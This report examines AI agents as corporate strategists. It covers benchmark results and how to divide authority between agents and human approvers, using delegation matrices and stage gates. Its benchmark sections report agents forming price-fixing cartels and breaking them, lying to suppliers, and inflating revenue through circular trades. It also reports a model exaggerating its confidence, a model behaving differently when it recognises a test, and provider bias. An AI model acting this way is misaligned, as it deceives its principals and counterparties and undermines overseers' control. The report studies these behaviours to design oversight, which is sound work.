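*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, June 2026), from Yale and the Abu Dhabi AI university MBZUAI, introduces a second benchmark called CEO-Bench, unrelated to Princeton's. The model reads about a firm with several business units, its past decisions, and the views of four executives responsible for finance, technology, operations and marketing, who each have different information and priorities. The model then decides how much money to move and between which units, but does not run the firm from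 day to day.

Fixed rules score each plan out of 100 on whether it weighs the executives' views against one another, is as bold as the situation warrants, takes past decisions into account, and respects limits such as a unit's maximum share. The rules score the decision rather than its outcome, so luck does not affect the score. However, a high score means only that the plan fits their designers' idea of good strategy.

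Dai and colleagues gave five models thirteen scenarios each. Of the 65 plans, only five broke the hard limits, but 21 were too timid for the company's situation. In one scenario, a company had about eight months of cash left and a promising new platform. The marketing chief wanted to move 20–25% of resources, while the finance chief warned that a large shift could alarm the lenders. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 21%, roughly what the marketing chief wanted, and scored 54. GPT-OSS-20B moved 12%, left room to move more later, and scored 85.

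In another scenario, the company had been building up a unit whose market then shrank by 35%. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved only 3% of resources and scored 35, while Qwen-Plus moved 22% and scored 88. Haiku had been too bold in the first scenario and was too cautious in this one, so a reviewer could not have corrected it by always asking for more caution. A reviewer would do better to check which executive's argument the plan follows and whether the agent has answered the others.

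All five models are small or old, and each had one attempt per scenario, so these scores are a poor guide to what today's best models can do. The distinction between a valid plan and a good one will probably still matter as models improve. Software can check that the sums add up and that no unit exceeds its limit, but a plan can pass these checks and still allocate the money badly.

### Making money by lying and cheating

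An agent can also reach its target in ways that its owners would not accept. *E-Commerce Bench* (August 2026) compares eighteen models on seven measures as they run online shops for a simulated year. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money, turning 100,000 into 1,431,425, but ranked 16th on fraud avoidance, so an organisation that chose its agent by profit alone would have picked one of the worst on that measure.

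#### Price-fixing between vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Vending-Bench 2, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a game from early 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel and the price of bottled water rose to $3.

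Later models did the same but were less faithful to their agreements. Inc. Russia describes games played in the summer between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and a Chinese model, Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost $1.50 to buy, for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5 cut its price too the next day, and GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to punish Opus 5. Across the games, Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

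In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers. In one run it reduced the prices it had been paying by about 21% and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged these lower prices. OpenAI's models regressed. Andon Labs never caught GPT-6 Astra lying, but GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model it had seen lie to suppliers. Claude models had also regressed before. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Fable 5 had returned to deceptive tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely given up.

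A clean record therefore doesn't carry over to the next version of a model, even from the same developer. Profits don't reveal the problem either, because a successful lie to a supplier appears in the accounts as a lower purchase price. To find such lies, a reviewer has to read some of the agent's emails and compare them with the information it had when it wrote them. Andon Labs used much the same test, counting a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

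These games don't show how often agents would break the law in a real business, because the instructions said that only the final bank balance counted and the models had identified the setting as a simulation. But a company that tells an agent only to maximise profit would be giving it a similar instruction.

#### Inflating the accounts

A board that must wait two years to judge a strategy will probably set interim targets, such as first-quarter revenue. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, tests what agents do under pressure from such targets. Its current version came out in November. Six agents run two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers, and trade with one another for 90 simulated days. The model under test runs one roaster, and its score is that roaster's net income.

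Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned an average of $15,925 and GPT-6 Astra $14,369, while Claude Opus 5.5 came third with $5,577. Three of the eight models earned less than a rule-based program, which made $3,163. None of the models cheated in these runs.

Sugiura and colleagues then told both roasters that they had to reach $20,000 of revenue in 30 days or be replaced, and that nothing else mattered. No model had earned that much without a target. GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, suggested to its rival that they sell each other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, with payment due in 90 days. Each company would book $30,000 of revenue without needing any cash before the test ended, and would finish with as much coffee as it started with.

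The outcome depended on which model ran the rival. Kimi K3.1 Pro and a second GPT-6 Astra each completed such a trade in all three runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in two of three. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused every time, replying that the revenue would have no economic substance.

Changing the target from revenue to profit did not stop the practice. In one run, two GPT-6 Astra agents sold each other a kilogram of unroasted coffee for $12,000 that had cost about $7. Each booked the sale as profit and recorded the kilogram it had bought as stock worth $12,000. One roaster later turned away real orders because filling them would have used up the expensive coffee.

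When the simulation wrote stock down to its market value at the end, inflated trades between the two GPT-6 Astra agents fell from three runs in three to one in three, and they disappeared with every other rival. The two agents then exploited a smaller gap in the accounting by holding back specialty coffee from retailers near the end and selling it to each other at the highest price the new rule would accept. A single sentence in the instructions, either warning of an audit or forbidding fraud, stopped the inflated trades. The agents then pursued the target by legitimate means, such as selling below cost, which is honest but still bad for the company.

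Three runs for each pair of models is a small sample, and the prompt may have encouraged the behavior by calling every other measure irrelevant. Still, a reviewer who relies on interim figures should choose ones that the agent cannot produce by agreement with a trading partner. Cash received from customers, for example, is harder to fake than revenue. The reviewer can also check who the buyer is in any unusually large sale, especially if that company uses an agent too.

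### What a simulated year leaves out

The simulations differ considerably in how closely they resemble a strategic decision. The most important difference is how long the agent's actions take to have an effect.

| Simulation | Simulated time | How late effects arrive | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2, by Andon Labs | 1 year | Days to weeks | A calculated estimate |
| CEO-Bench, by Chen and colleagues | 500 days | Mostly weeks | A tuned rule-based program |
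| EnterpriseArena, by Han and colleagues | 11 years | 1–6 months for new capital, years for debt | Two finance professionals |
| CEO-Bench, by Dai and colleagues | A few decision rounds | Later rounds | None |
| CoffeeBench, by Sugiura and colleagues | 90 days | Days to weeks, up to 90 days for payment | Two rule-based programs |

Only EnterpriseArena clearly tests decisions with horizons beyond six months, because the money raised in the first two years determines whether the company survives the fourth. It is also the oldest of the 2026 tests, and the models it tested are several generations behind. Its low survival rate therefore doesn't show how well GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 would do, but no comparable result shows that they can plan reliably this far ahead.

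All these simulations have fixed rules. Customers' tastes change and recessions occur, but no regulator bans the product and no invention makes it obsolete. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation omits shocks such as a funding shortage lasting several years. The goal is also fixed, and the agent usually knows it from the start. In a real company, much of strategy is deciding what to aim for, and directors may disagree about whether they want growth, safety or a quick sale. An agent that excels at maximising cash on day 500 has not shown that it can help directors choose a goal.

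Simulations can also make agents look worse than they are. Chen and colleagues found that results changed greatly with the harness around the model. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse in their developers' own coding tools than in a plain harness built for the test. An organisation that designed its harness for planning might get better results from the same model. The reviewer should treat a benchmark score as a measure of the model and its harness together.

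Some models also recognise the test. According to 新智元, Andon Labs found that Fable 5.2 recalled reading the Vending-Bench paper, including how the benchmark set demand for each product. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, Fable 5.2 treated the event as a possible trap. It placed small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the model's twelfth place. Still, the score partly measures how the model behaves when it believes it is being watched. If a company gave it a real budget, it might make bolder decisions or behave worse.

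Tests with real money avoid that problem but are too short to provide much evidence about strategy. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the newest models each invented and ran five real online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business began with $1,000 on 30 November and had no human help. All fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, at $89, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at $203 and Gemini 4 Neon at $256. Astra ranked first mainly because it spent so little; it sold nothing, while Fable 5.2's businesses made eleven sales in total. Most new businesses lose money in their first three days, whoever runs them, so these losses are a poor measure of whether any of the ideas were good.

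The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of human results to compare with the agents'. A board choosing between an agent's plan and a manager's needs to know which is better, and an agent that fails half the time might still plan better than some managers. Only EnterpriseArena had people play the whole simulation, and it had just two. They may have been the same two experts who checked the simulator's accounts, since both pairs had the same professional experience (more than eight years and more than fourteen). If so, they knew more about how the simulator works than the agents did. Their success shows that the company could be saved, but not how often an ordinary finance chief would have saved it.

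## How can authority be divided between an agent and human approvers?

An agent that makes $11 million in one simulated run and goes bankrupt in the next is worth consulting but risky to leave in charge. Organisations have six main ways to use its planning while limiting its authority. The agent can offer several options, propose a single plan, act within limits, act unless someone objects in time, or refer a decision to a human approver when a stated condition arises. The organisation can also reserve some decisions for people. Most organisations will need several of these at once. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, describes authority as a continuum, in which people and agents can hold different shares at different stages of the same decision.

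### The agent offers options and a person chooses

In the warehouse case, the agent might give the board four ways to cut the cost per order, with the price and risks of each, and the board would pick one. This suits decisions that depend on what the organisation wants, since analysis can't determine how much risk directors ought to accept. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Great Power Shift* recommends this approach and cites Sanofi, a drug company that uses AI to help its leaders move money out of underperforming research projects. People tend to keep funding such projects because they have already spent so much on them. The evidence of success comes from Sanofi itself, and the magazine produced the article with TCS, an IT services company.

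When a human approver chooses from a list of options, the usual failure is that whoever writes the list makes much of the decision. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that the AI's developer also influences that list. Training a model towards values such as safety and honesty narrows the range of recommendations it will make, and a customer can't widen that range by rewriting the prompt. Park tested GPT, Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, from before and after this training, on 20 decisions with two options each. The trained Llama was much less able than the earlier version to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. In a separate task, training also changed which stakeholders' interests the model prioritised.

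Park calculates how hard such a model is to move. If it picks one option with probability p under a neutral description, bringing it to even odds takes a shift of at least

½ × ln(1 / (4p(1 − p)))

which is 0.51 when p is 90% and 1.61 when p is 99%. Both models would look much the same to a board that asked once, but the second is three times as hard to shift. A board can run a rough version of this test by changing a fact that ought to matter. If the agent learns that the company may sell the warehouse next year and still ranks robots first, the directors should find out why.

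### The agent proposes one plan and a person approves

A single plan takes less time to consider than four, so the directors can examine it in more detail. Having the agent submit one plan for approval works best on technical questions, where checking a plan is easier than devising one, and when the approver knows enough to reject a bad plan. Otherwise the approver is likely to approve plans without properly examining them.

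*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) shows that rubber-stamping can be rational. In its model, a principal (here the board) and an agent look for a good project among several that seem alike at first. The board learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. The board gains *B* from its own favourite project but only a share of *B*, on average *a*, from the agent's favourite, because the two want somewhat different things. Anyone who has learned nothing avoids picking a project alone, because at least one would be very bad.

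| Who is informed | Probability | Board's gain if it has the final say | Board's gain if the agent has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | E × e | B | aB |
| Only the board | E × (1 − e) | B | B |
| Only the agent | (1 − E) × e | aB | aB |
| Neither | (1 − E) × (1 − e) | 0 | 0 |

The final say makes a difference only when both are informed. If everyone's effort stays the same, keeping formal authority is therefore worth

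E × e × (B − aB) = E × e × B × (1 − a)

With E = 0.2, e = 0.9, B = $10 million and a = 0.8, that is $360,000. If the directors are so busy that E falls to 0.05, it is $90,000. If waiting for approval costs $200,000, it would make sense in the first case but not in the second.

An uninformed board in this model does best to approve whatever it receives, because the agent's choice is better on average than doing nothing. The remedy is to inform the board. When the board has the final say, each extra percentage point of E is worth (1 − ea) × B / 100, or $28,000 with the figures above. Raising E from 5% to 20% would be worth $420,000, enough to pay for a good deal of independent analysis. But the return falls as the agent improves. With e at 0.99 and a at 0.95, an extra point is worth only about $6,000, so directors who then read proposals less closely may be responding to incentives.

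The weak point in this reasoning is the estimate of a, which nobody can make well for an agent that has never completed a two-year plan. Because a is an average, it can also hide rare, large losses. Suppose the agent's choice usually gives the board 80% of B but loses $30 million one time in twenty. The average share drops to 61%, and the $360,000 becomes $702,000. A company that estimates a from an agent's ordinary successes will therefore undervalue its own right to refuse.

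Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who get involved only when the documents arrive usually have to approve them, because they have no time left to investigate. The manufacturer's board would do better to start its own inquiries on the day it gives the agent the goal.

### Does overruling an agent discourage it?

So far the calculation has held effort fixed. In the full model, investigating takes effort, and the agent does it partly in the hope of getting its favourite project. The more often the board is informed and overrules the agent, the less the agent investigates. When the board gives the agent formal authority, it promises not to overrule it, and the extra initiative can be worth more than the lost control. With the figures above and E fixed at 0.2, the company would break even if delegation raised the agent's chance of being informed from 90% to 96%.

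This part of the theory probably applies only weakly to AI. A manager whose last three proposals were rejected may stop preparing a fourth. An AI agent investigates as thoroughly as its instructions, computing budget and abilities allow, and the company can order another round of analysis for far less than a manager's time would cost. Agents can also be passive when nobody overrules them. GPT-5.4 did almost nothing for years as finance chief of a simulated lender.

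The effect could return in two ways. An agent that remembers which of its proposals the board refused might offer only what the board has liked before, and a model that a developer trains on reviewers' approvals might learn to do the same. In either case, the agent would do as much work as before, but on a narrower set of ideas.

If initiative matters less, one of the main arguments for giving authority away is weaker. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the best organisation always overloads its bosses with subordinates, because a boss with too much to read can't stifle everyone's initiative. Without the effect on initiative, their equation gives no reason for overload. The company should then stop adding agents when the value of one more would only match the value of the reviewer's attention it would take up. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero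 (2026) say that organisations need to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or error.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a principal that gives the final say to either an employee or an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the principal wants, but the employee can learn useful things by making an effort. The employee has less reason to make that effort if the AI will decide anyway, a danger that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compares to people falling asleep at the wheel. The principal is therefore more likely to give the employee authority when it needs the employee's effort. It may even prefer a less reliable or somewhat biased AI, because the employee then has to stay alert.

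In both models, people investigate less when they don't have the final say. Aghion and Tirole are concerned with the subordinate who makes proposals, and Athey, Bryan and Gans with the person working alongside the AI. The second concern is more serious for AI planning agents. If a board will need to judge the robots in month eight, it should give someone a real decision to make about them before then, or nobody will have much reason to learn how they work. Deliberately buying a worse AI seems a clumsy way to give people that reason.

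### The agent acts first

Waiting for approval causes too much delay when decisions are frequent, so organisations let agents make some of them alone. Under **delegated limits**, the agent acts freely below a set amount of money, time or risk and needs approval above it. This suits decisions that are numerous, similar and easy to correct, such as stock orders. Limits on individual decisions fail when small decisions add up to a large one, so the organisation also needs a cap on the total. They also fail when a cheap choice, such as a $5,000 database, commits the organisation for ten years.

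Under a **veto window**, the agent announces what it will do and goes ahead unless someone objects in time. For example, it might tell the operations manager on Monday that it will change delivery companies on Friday. This works for reversible decisions of moderate importance, provided that somebody has a reason to object and the knowledge to do so. However, silence may mean that the manager agrees, is on holiday, or hasn't opened the message. In a safer version, the manager has a named deputy, and the countdown starts only when one of them opens the notice.

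Some organisations let approvers veto a plan after work has begun. Aghion and Tirole call this "contingent delegation", and point out that the principal will overrule the agent only if the gain exceeds the cost of reversal. Suppose a board learns in month four of a robot project that a second shift of workers would have been worth $2 million more. If stopping the project would cost $3 million, the board does better to continue. A veto on a long project is therefore most useful just before an expensive commitment.

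### A delegation-of-authority matrix

Many companies already have a table that lists kinds of decision and shows who may commit the company, and up to what amount. An AI agent can have its own column in this delegation-of-authority matrix. The manufacturer's might look like this, with invented figures:

| Decision | Agent alone | Manager's approval | Board's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders from existing suppliers | Up to $20,000 each and $300,000 a month | Above either limit | Not needed |
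| New supply contracts | Under $50,000, with one month's notice to cancel | Up to $1 million and one year | Anything larger or longer |
| Transfers between projects | Up to 2% of a project's budget per quarter, after a five-day veto window | Up to 10% | Above 10% |
| New software | Free trials without company data | Contracts with a tested way to leave | Replacing a core system |
| The agent's own limits | Never | Reductions only | Increases |

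Money is only one of the conditions in the columns. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven task characteristics that affect delegation. For strategic decisions, the most useful are how bad a failure would be, how much the task costs, how long it takes, how easily someone can verify the result and how far the task's effects can be undone.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats permissions as a way to adjust the total cost of delegation. Letting an agent do more reduces what the organisation spends on monitoring but increases the losses from bad actions. Those losses are worse when results arrive late, because an agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone recognises it. Limits should therefore be tighter for decisions with long horizons than for short-term decisions involving the same amount of money.

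A fixed matrix will go out of date as agents improve. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting an agent's authority continuously as evidence of its performance comes in. That could work well for the first row of the manufacturer's matrix, where results arrive every week, but 18-month commitments provide little evidence on which to base adjustments.

### Enforcing the limits

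The easiest way to apply the matrix is to write the limits into the agent's instructions, but this is a weak safeguard because the agent may misread an instruction, reason its way around it or forget it, as Luna forgot its attendance policy. The alternative is to put the limits in the harness, where *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) places approval gates and permissions.

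*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes one design in which the organisation writes a machine-readable specification of a system's agents, tools, data sources and human checkpoints, along with a "behavioral envelope" that defines what the system may do. One layer of software sits between the agents and everything they use, checks their requests against the envelope and records them. Another layer controls any change to the system's structure or permissions.

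Suppose the manufacturer's agent wants to pay $80,000 to a new supplier. It has no bank password, so it sends a request to the payment software, which holds the payment because it exceeds the $50,000 limit. The software contacts the bank only if a manager approves the request. The limit works even if the agent is confused or dishonest, because the software enforces it without relying on the agent's restraint. Luo and Leon-Garcia have demonstrated some of the core mechanisms in a prototype, but that is far from showing that the design would withstand a capable agent looking for gaps.

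Software is good at checking amounts, dates and payees, but poor at recognising strategy. An agent might present an 18-month commitment as six three-month contracts. It could also promise a supplier three years of orders in an email that involves no payment. The payment software should therefore add up contracts with the same supplier, and someone other than the agent should decide which row of the matrix a decision belongs to. Messages that make promises need a separate approval step before they are sent.

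### Escalation and reserved decisions

Under **escalation**, the agent continues until a stated condition is met, then passes the decision to someone with more authority. Tomašev and colleagues prefer this to fixed checkpoints when the situation is uncertain, because trouble may arise between scheduled reviews. It works best when the organisation can describe the signs of trouble in advance.

Human approval can fail when approvers rely on the agent's own report of its confidence. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tested a language model playing an agent that earns a fee each time a user gives it a task. The model was told its true chance of success and reported its confidence to the user, who then decided whether to delegate. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it had been told it would probably fail. It still overstated its confidence on real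 tasks, where it had to estimate its own accuracy.

Arghal and colleagues calculate that this way of reporting would destroy 68% of the gains from delegation. About 71% of that loss comes from information missing from the reports, so even a user who knows that the agent exaggerates can't recover that part by discounting its claims. The game gave the model a clear reason to exaggerate. A company's planning agent may not have one, but an agent instructed to get its projects approved would be in a similar position.

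Conditions for returning a decision to human approvers are safer when someone other than the agent can measure them. The warehouse project might go back to the board if costs run 10% over budget, if a delivery is six weeks late or if the company's cash falls below $15 million, with the figures coming straight from the accounts. These triggers miss problems that nobody foresaw. Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to stop and ask when a request is permissible but ambiguous. This is a useful supplement, but it again depends on the agent's own judgement.

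An agent has no authority to make a **reserved decision**, whatever the amount or urgency. Companies have long divided authority this way. Aghion and Tirole note that shareholders leave wide powers to directors but keep the right to decide on mergers and elect the board. The pattern suits rare decisions that could do lasting damage, though people disagree about which decisions to reserve. It fails in a way that is hard to notice if the human decision-makers rely only on the agent's analysis. Reserving a very large number of decisions makes this likely, because the decision-makers will be well informed about very few of them.

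### Applying the patterns to strategic decisions

The three common kinds of strategic decision differ in what an organisation can get back, so they call for different approvers.

| Decision | What the organisation commits | What it can undo | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource allocation | Money, staff time and computing power | Unspent money and, with notice, staff assignments | The agent for small transfers, a budget holder for larger ones, the board for the yearly division |
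| Technology adoption | Fees, training, and data in a supplier's format | A trial, or a contract with an exit clause and a tested way to export data | An executive with no stake in the supplier, after a technical review; the board for core systems |
| Changes to operational strategy | Jobs, sites and customer relationships | A pilot at one site, but rarely a closure or mass redundancies | The board, choosing from options after it hears from the managers affected |

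Delegated limits work best for resource allocation, because money can be released in parts. They work poorly for technology adoption, where the price may be the smallest part of the commitment. An operational change affects people who never see the agent's reasoning, so someone who will have to answer to them should decide. A mixed proposal like the warehouse robots should follow the strictest row that applies.

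### When the agent recommends AI

Technology adoption raises a further problem because an agent's developer may profit from what the agent recommends. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 20 programming scenarios, each needing an outside service, such as file storage, that several companies offer. They measured how often a model picked its affiliated company's services, then subtracted how often three unaffiliated models picked that company's services.

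When the models wrote code in reply to a request, six of the ten affiliated models favoured their own company's services by a statistically significant margin. The largest margin was 18.8 percentage points, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When models worked as agents and built a program of ten files, all seven affiliated models tested favoured their own company's services, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's margin rose to 39.2 points. Once it had used a Google service in the first file, Google's services had a 90.3% share in later files that did unrelated jobs. This persistence isn't always a fault, since a company may have good reasons to stay with one supplier, such as simpler billing, but it means that a person should choose the supplier before the agent starts building.

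Asking the agent to consider the alternatives is not a reliable remedy. When Catal and colleagues showed agents the documented options, the margin for Amazon's Nova Pro fell from 51.0 points to 10.6, but the margin for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 13.1 to 19.6. They caution that their results show what models choose, not intent. The models tested are also no longer the newest. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) describes a related problem that is easier to miss, in which a model changes the services in a user's existing code without authorisation.

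Models may also favour AI in general. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for advice on investments, study, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in 75% of the lists of five recommendations, usually in first place. That could be sound advice, given how fast the industry has grown, but the paper's salary experiment is stronger evidence of bias. Changing only a job title to an AI-related one raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%, while the real AI jobs in the comparison paid only 2.7% more than similar jobs. The same optimism could inflate the estimates in a proposal to buy AI software, such as the hours the software will save.

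*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, 2024) reports that language models favour text written by language models, though the models it tested are now old. *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds* (TRAILS) describes University of Maryland research which suggests that models screening job applicants may prefer résumés that the same model wrote. An agent might similarly favour an AI-written plan over a manager's.

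These preferences can change quickly. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, showed models the track records of a human expert and an algorithm, and asked them to bet on one. In 2024 most models leaned towards the algorithm even when the human had done better. When Bo and colleagues repeated the test in January 2026, newer models were much better at picking the stronger predictor, and the remaining bias was borderline. But the models' stated trust had shifted from favouring human experts to favouring algorithms. An organisation should therefore test the agent it uses, and test again after each change of model.

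One inexpensive test is to give the agent the same brief twice, swapping the suppliers' names the second time. If the ranking follows the names rather than the products, the board should disregard the ranking. The board can also have someone other than the agent estimate the cost of an option that involves no new AI, and require each proposal to state which company developed the agent's model.

An agent may also recommend giving itself more authority, perhaps by proposing a higher spending limit because approvals take too long. The closest evidence is Arghal and colleagues' game, in which the agent got more work by exaggerating. Such a proposal can be hard to resist because the time saved is real and easy to count, while the loss of control is not recorded in the accounts. The agent can report how long each approval takes, but people should decide what to do about delays, and the agent should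 have no means of changing its own permissions.

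## When should humans review a plan that runs for a year or more?

A delegation matrix shows who must approve a decision, but a plan that runs for a year or more needs more than one approval. If the board approves everything at the start, it decides when it knows least about how the plan will turn out. The agent will also keep revising the plan as prices and suppliers change, so by month ten the company may be carrying out a plan the board never saw.

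Approving every action is unworkable. An agent that takes 200 actions each working day would take about 78,000 over 18 months. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 2,600 hours, which is most of a full-time job. The reviewer might still miss the most serious problem. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent departs from its goal gradually, through actions that each look plausible.

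A few thorough reviews would take much less work than many brief ones and probably catch more problems. The best time for a review, as for a veto, is usually just before the organisation gives up something it can't easily recover.

### Stage gates and other ways to time a review

A **stage gate** divides a programme into parts and releases money for one part at a time. At each gate, the approvers can continue, change the plan or stop. The theory comes from financial options, which give the holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something later. A "real option" applies the same idea to projects. A company that pays for a pilot gains the right to build the rest, but can drop the project if the pilot goes badly. Venture capitalists fund start-ups in a similar way, and *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* gives the example of funding a prototype before deciding on the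 rest. With an AI agent, the payment software should withhold money for later stages so that the agent can't start them early.

Some problems appear between gates, so the organisation also needs **review triggers**, which are escalation conditions for the whole plan. People should write them before the work begins, when nobody has a reason to excuse a poor result.

Approvals can also **expire**. A plan with an expiring approval stops unless someone renews it, whereas an ordinary approval lets the plan continue until someone objects. Zhu and Cai distinguish an agent's memory and its record of unfinished tasks from lasting authority. An agent that still remembers its instructions in month 14 doesn't necessarily still have permission to follow them. Expiry also protects against neglect. When Han and colleagues had agents act as a simulated company's finance chief, GPT-5.4 relied on increasingly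 outdated information for 27 months. An approval that lapsed after six months would have made someone check its work. Stopping abruptly halfway through an installation could do damage, so an expired approval should block new commitments but let the agent honour existing ones.

At least once a year, people should re-examine the goal separately from the plan's progress. The manufacturer's agent might be on schedule to cut the cost per order by 15%, and a progress report would show no problem, even though customers have started to care more about same-day delivery.

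Finally, the organisation can **keep a way to return** to its old arrangements. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) calls a change irreversible if, at the time of recovery, the agent has no operation that would restore the earlier state with the information it then has. By this definition, a change may be reversible on the day a company signs a contract but irreversible by month nine, because the last people who could run the old system have left. The manufacturer could run one shift a month on the old equipment to check that it still can. This costs money, so the board should also decide when the robots have proved reliable enough to end these shifts.

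### What a gate is worth

Suppose the manufacturer's agent proposes a $12 million warehouse programme, smaller than the earlier robot plan. It has a 60% chance of succeeding, which would be worth $20 million, and a 40% chance of failing, which would leave assets worth $2 million. In millions of dollars, committing everything at the start is worth on average

0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 2 − 12 = 0.8

Now suppose the company can spend $3 million on a pilot that reveals the outcome before it spends the other $9 million. If the news is good, it spends the $9 million and receives $20 million. If the news is bad, it stops, and a stopped project returns nothing. The average value becomes

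0.6 × (20 − 9) − 3 = 3.6

The extra $2.8 million comes from the 40% of cases in which the pilot lets the company avoid spending $9 million to get $2 million back, not from any increase in the programme's chance of success.

This calculation assumes that reviewers always act on bad news. If they stop only a fraction *r* of failing projects, the value is 0.8 + 2.8*r*. At *r* = 0 they wave everything through, and the gate adds nothing. They may also stop some good projects. Each of these would have gained $11 million after the pilot, so stopping a fraction *f* of them costs 0.6 × 11 × *f*, or 6.6*f*. If *D* is the cost of the delay and of the review itself, the value is

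V = 0.8 + 2.8r − 6.6f − D

The gate no longer benefits the company once *D* reaches 2.8*r* − 6.6*f*, because the company would then do equally well by committing everything at the start.

| Reviewers | Failing projects stopped (r) | Good projects stopped (f) | Value the gate adds, before delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | $2.80 million |
| Good | 80% | 10% | $1.58 million |
| Lenient | 30% | 0% | $0.84 million |
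| Overcautious | 90% | 40% | −$0.12 million |
| Deciding by coin toss | 50% | 50% | −$1.90 million |

If each month of waiting costs $250,000, a gate with good reviewers saves money only if it delays the programme by less than about six months. The overcautious reviewers lose money even if they decide instantly. They catch nearly every failure, but they also stop good projects, and each good project stopped costs $11 million, compared with $7 million for each bad one allowed to continue.

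Gates are worth less when the agent plans well. If the programme had a 90% chance of success, the good reviewers would lose the company $0.43 million before counting any delay, because they would have few failures to catch and many good projects to stop by mistake. Gates are worth more when failure would be more expensive. If failure cost the company a further $20 million instead of leaving it with $2 million, the same reviewers would add $1.33 million even with a 90% chance of success. An organisation should therefore be slow to remove a gate just because the agent usually succeeds.

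The most doubtful assumption is that the pilot reveals the outcome. If the warehouse is busiest in December, a pilot that ends in October may reveal little, and then even excellent reviewers will have a low *r* or a high *f*. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) shows that measuring a problem before responding is worthwhile only when the result could change the response. If the directors would build the warehouse regardless of the pilot's result, they should skip the gate to save time.

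The example also assumes that stopping is free. If the agent signs contracts during the pilot that carry a $7 million cancellation charge, stopping a failing project saves nothing, and the gate is useless even with good reviewers. The approval for the pilot should therefore limit the agent's contractual commitments as well as its spending.

### Why gates fail to stop projects

Companies often let failing projects through their review gates. *Stage-Gate Escalation* (Klingebiel and Esser, 2020) examines how Sony Ericsson, a former mobile phone maker, allocated money to innovation projects. Early on, so much was uncertain that reviewers could hardly prove a business case wrong. Later they could have found the information, but by then people were focused on finishing and less inclined to update the business case. When someone did revise it downwards, the project got more attention from the organisation,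 which seems to have made cancellation less likely. The paper reports the same pattern at a second company.

An AI agent could help with the middle problem because it can easily recalculate a business case every week. But it could make the early problem worse, because it can produce a detailed and persuasive case for almost any proposal, and the detail doesn't make the forecast any easier to disprove.

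A vague goal causes similar trouble. If the robots miss their targets, someone may say the project was really about learning to automate, or that the robots might suit another site. These suggestions are sometimes right, and experimenting is valuable partly because the company is free to pursue them. But if any result can justify continuing, the company has lost its option to stop. Before the pilot begins, the board should write down which results would count as failure, and treat any new purpose as a new proposal with its own budget.

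Some firms stop too soon instead. *Staging Innovation Projects* finds that firms short of money that used staged project management abandoned a larger share of their projects, apparently before they had learned enough to judge them. Firms with money to spare used the stages to wait for information. *Firm-level effects of staged investments in innovation* (2020), an analysis of 2,790 German firms, finds that staging led to more new projects and more abandoned ones in well-funded firms than in firms short of money. The findings are compatible because the first concerns the share of projects abandoned and the second concerns the number. In the warehouse example, a tight budget may raise *f* even if the reviewers are competent. A board that stops a project because money has run out should record that reason, or it may later take the decision as evidence that the agent planned badly.

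### Forty small contracts

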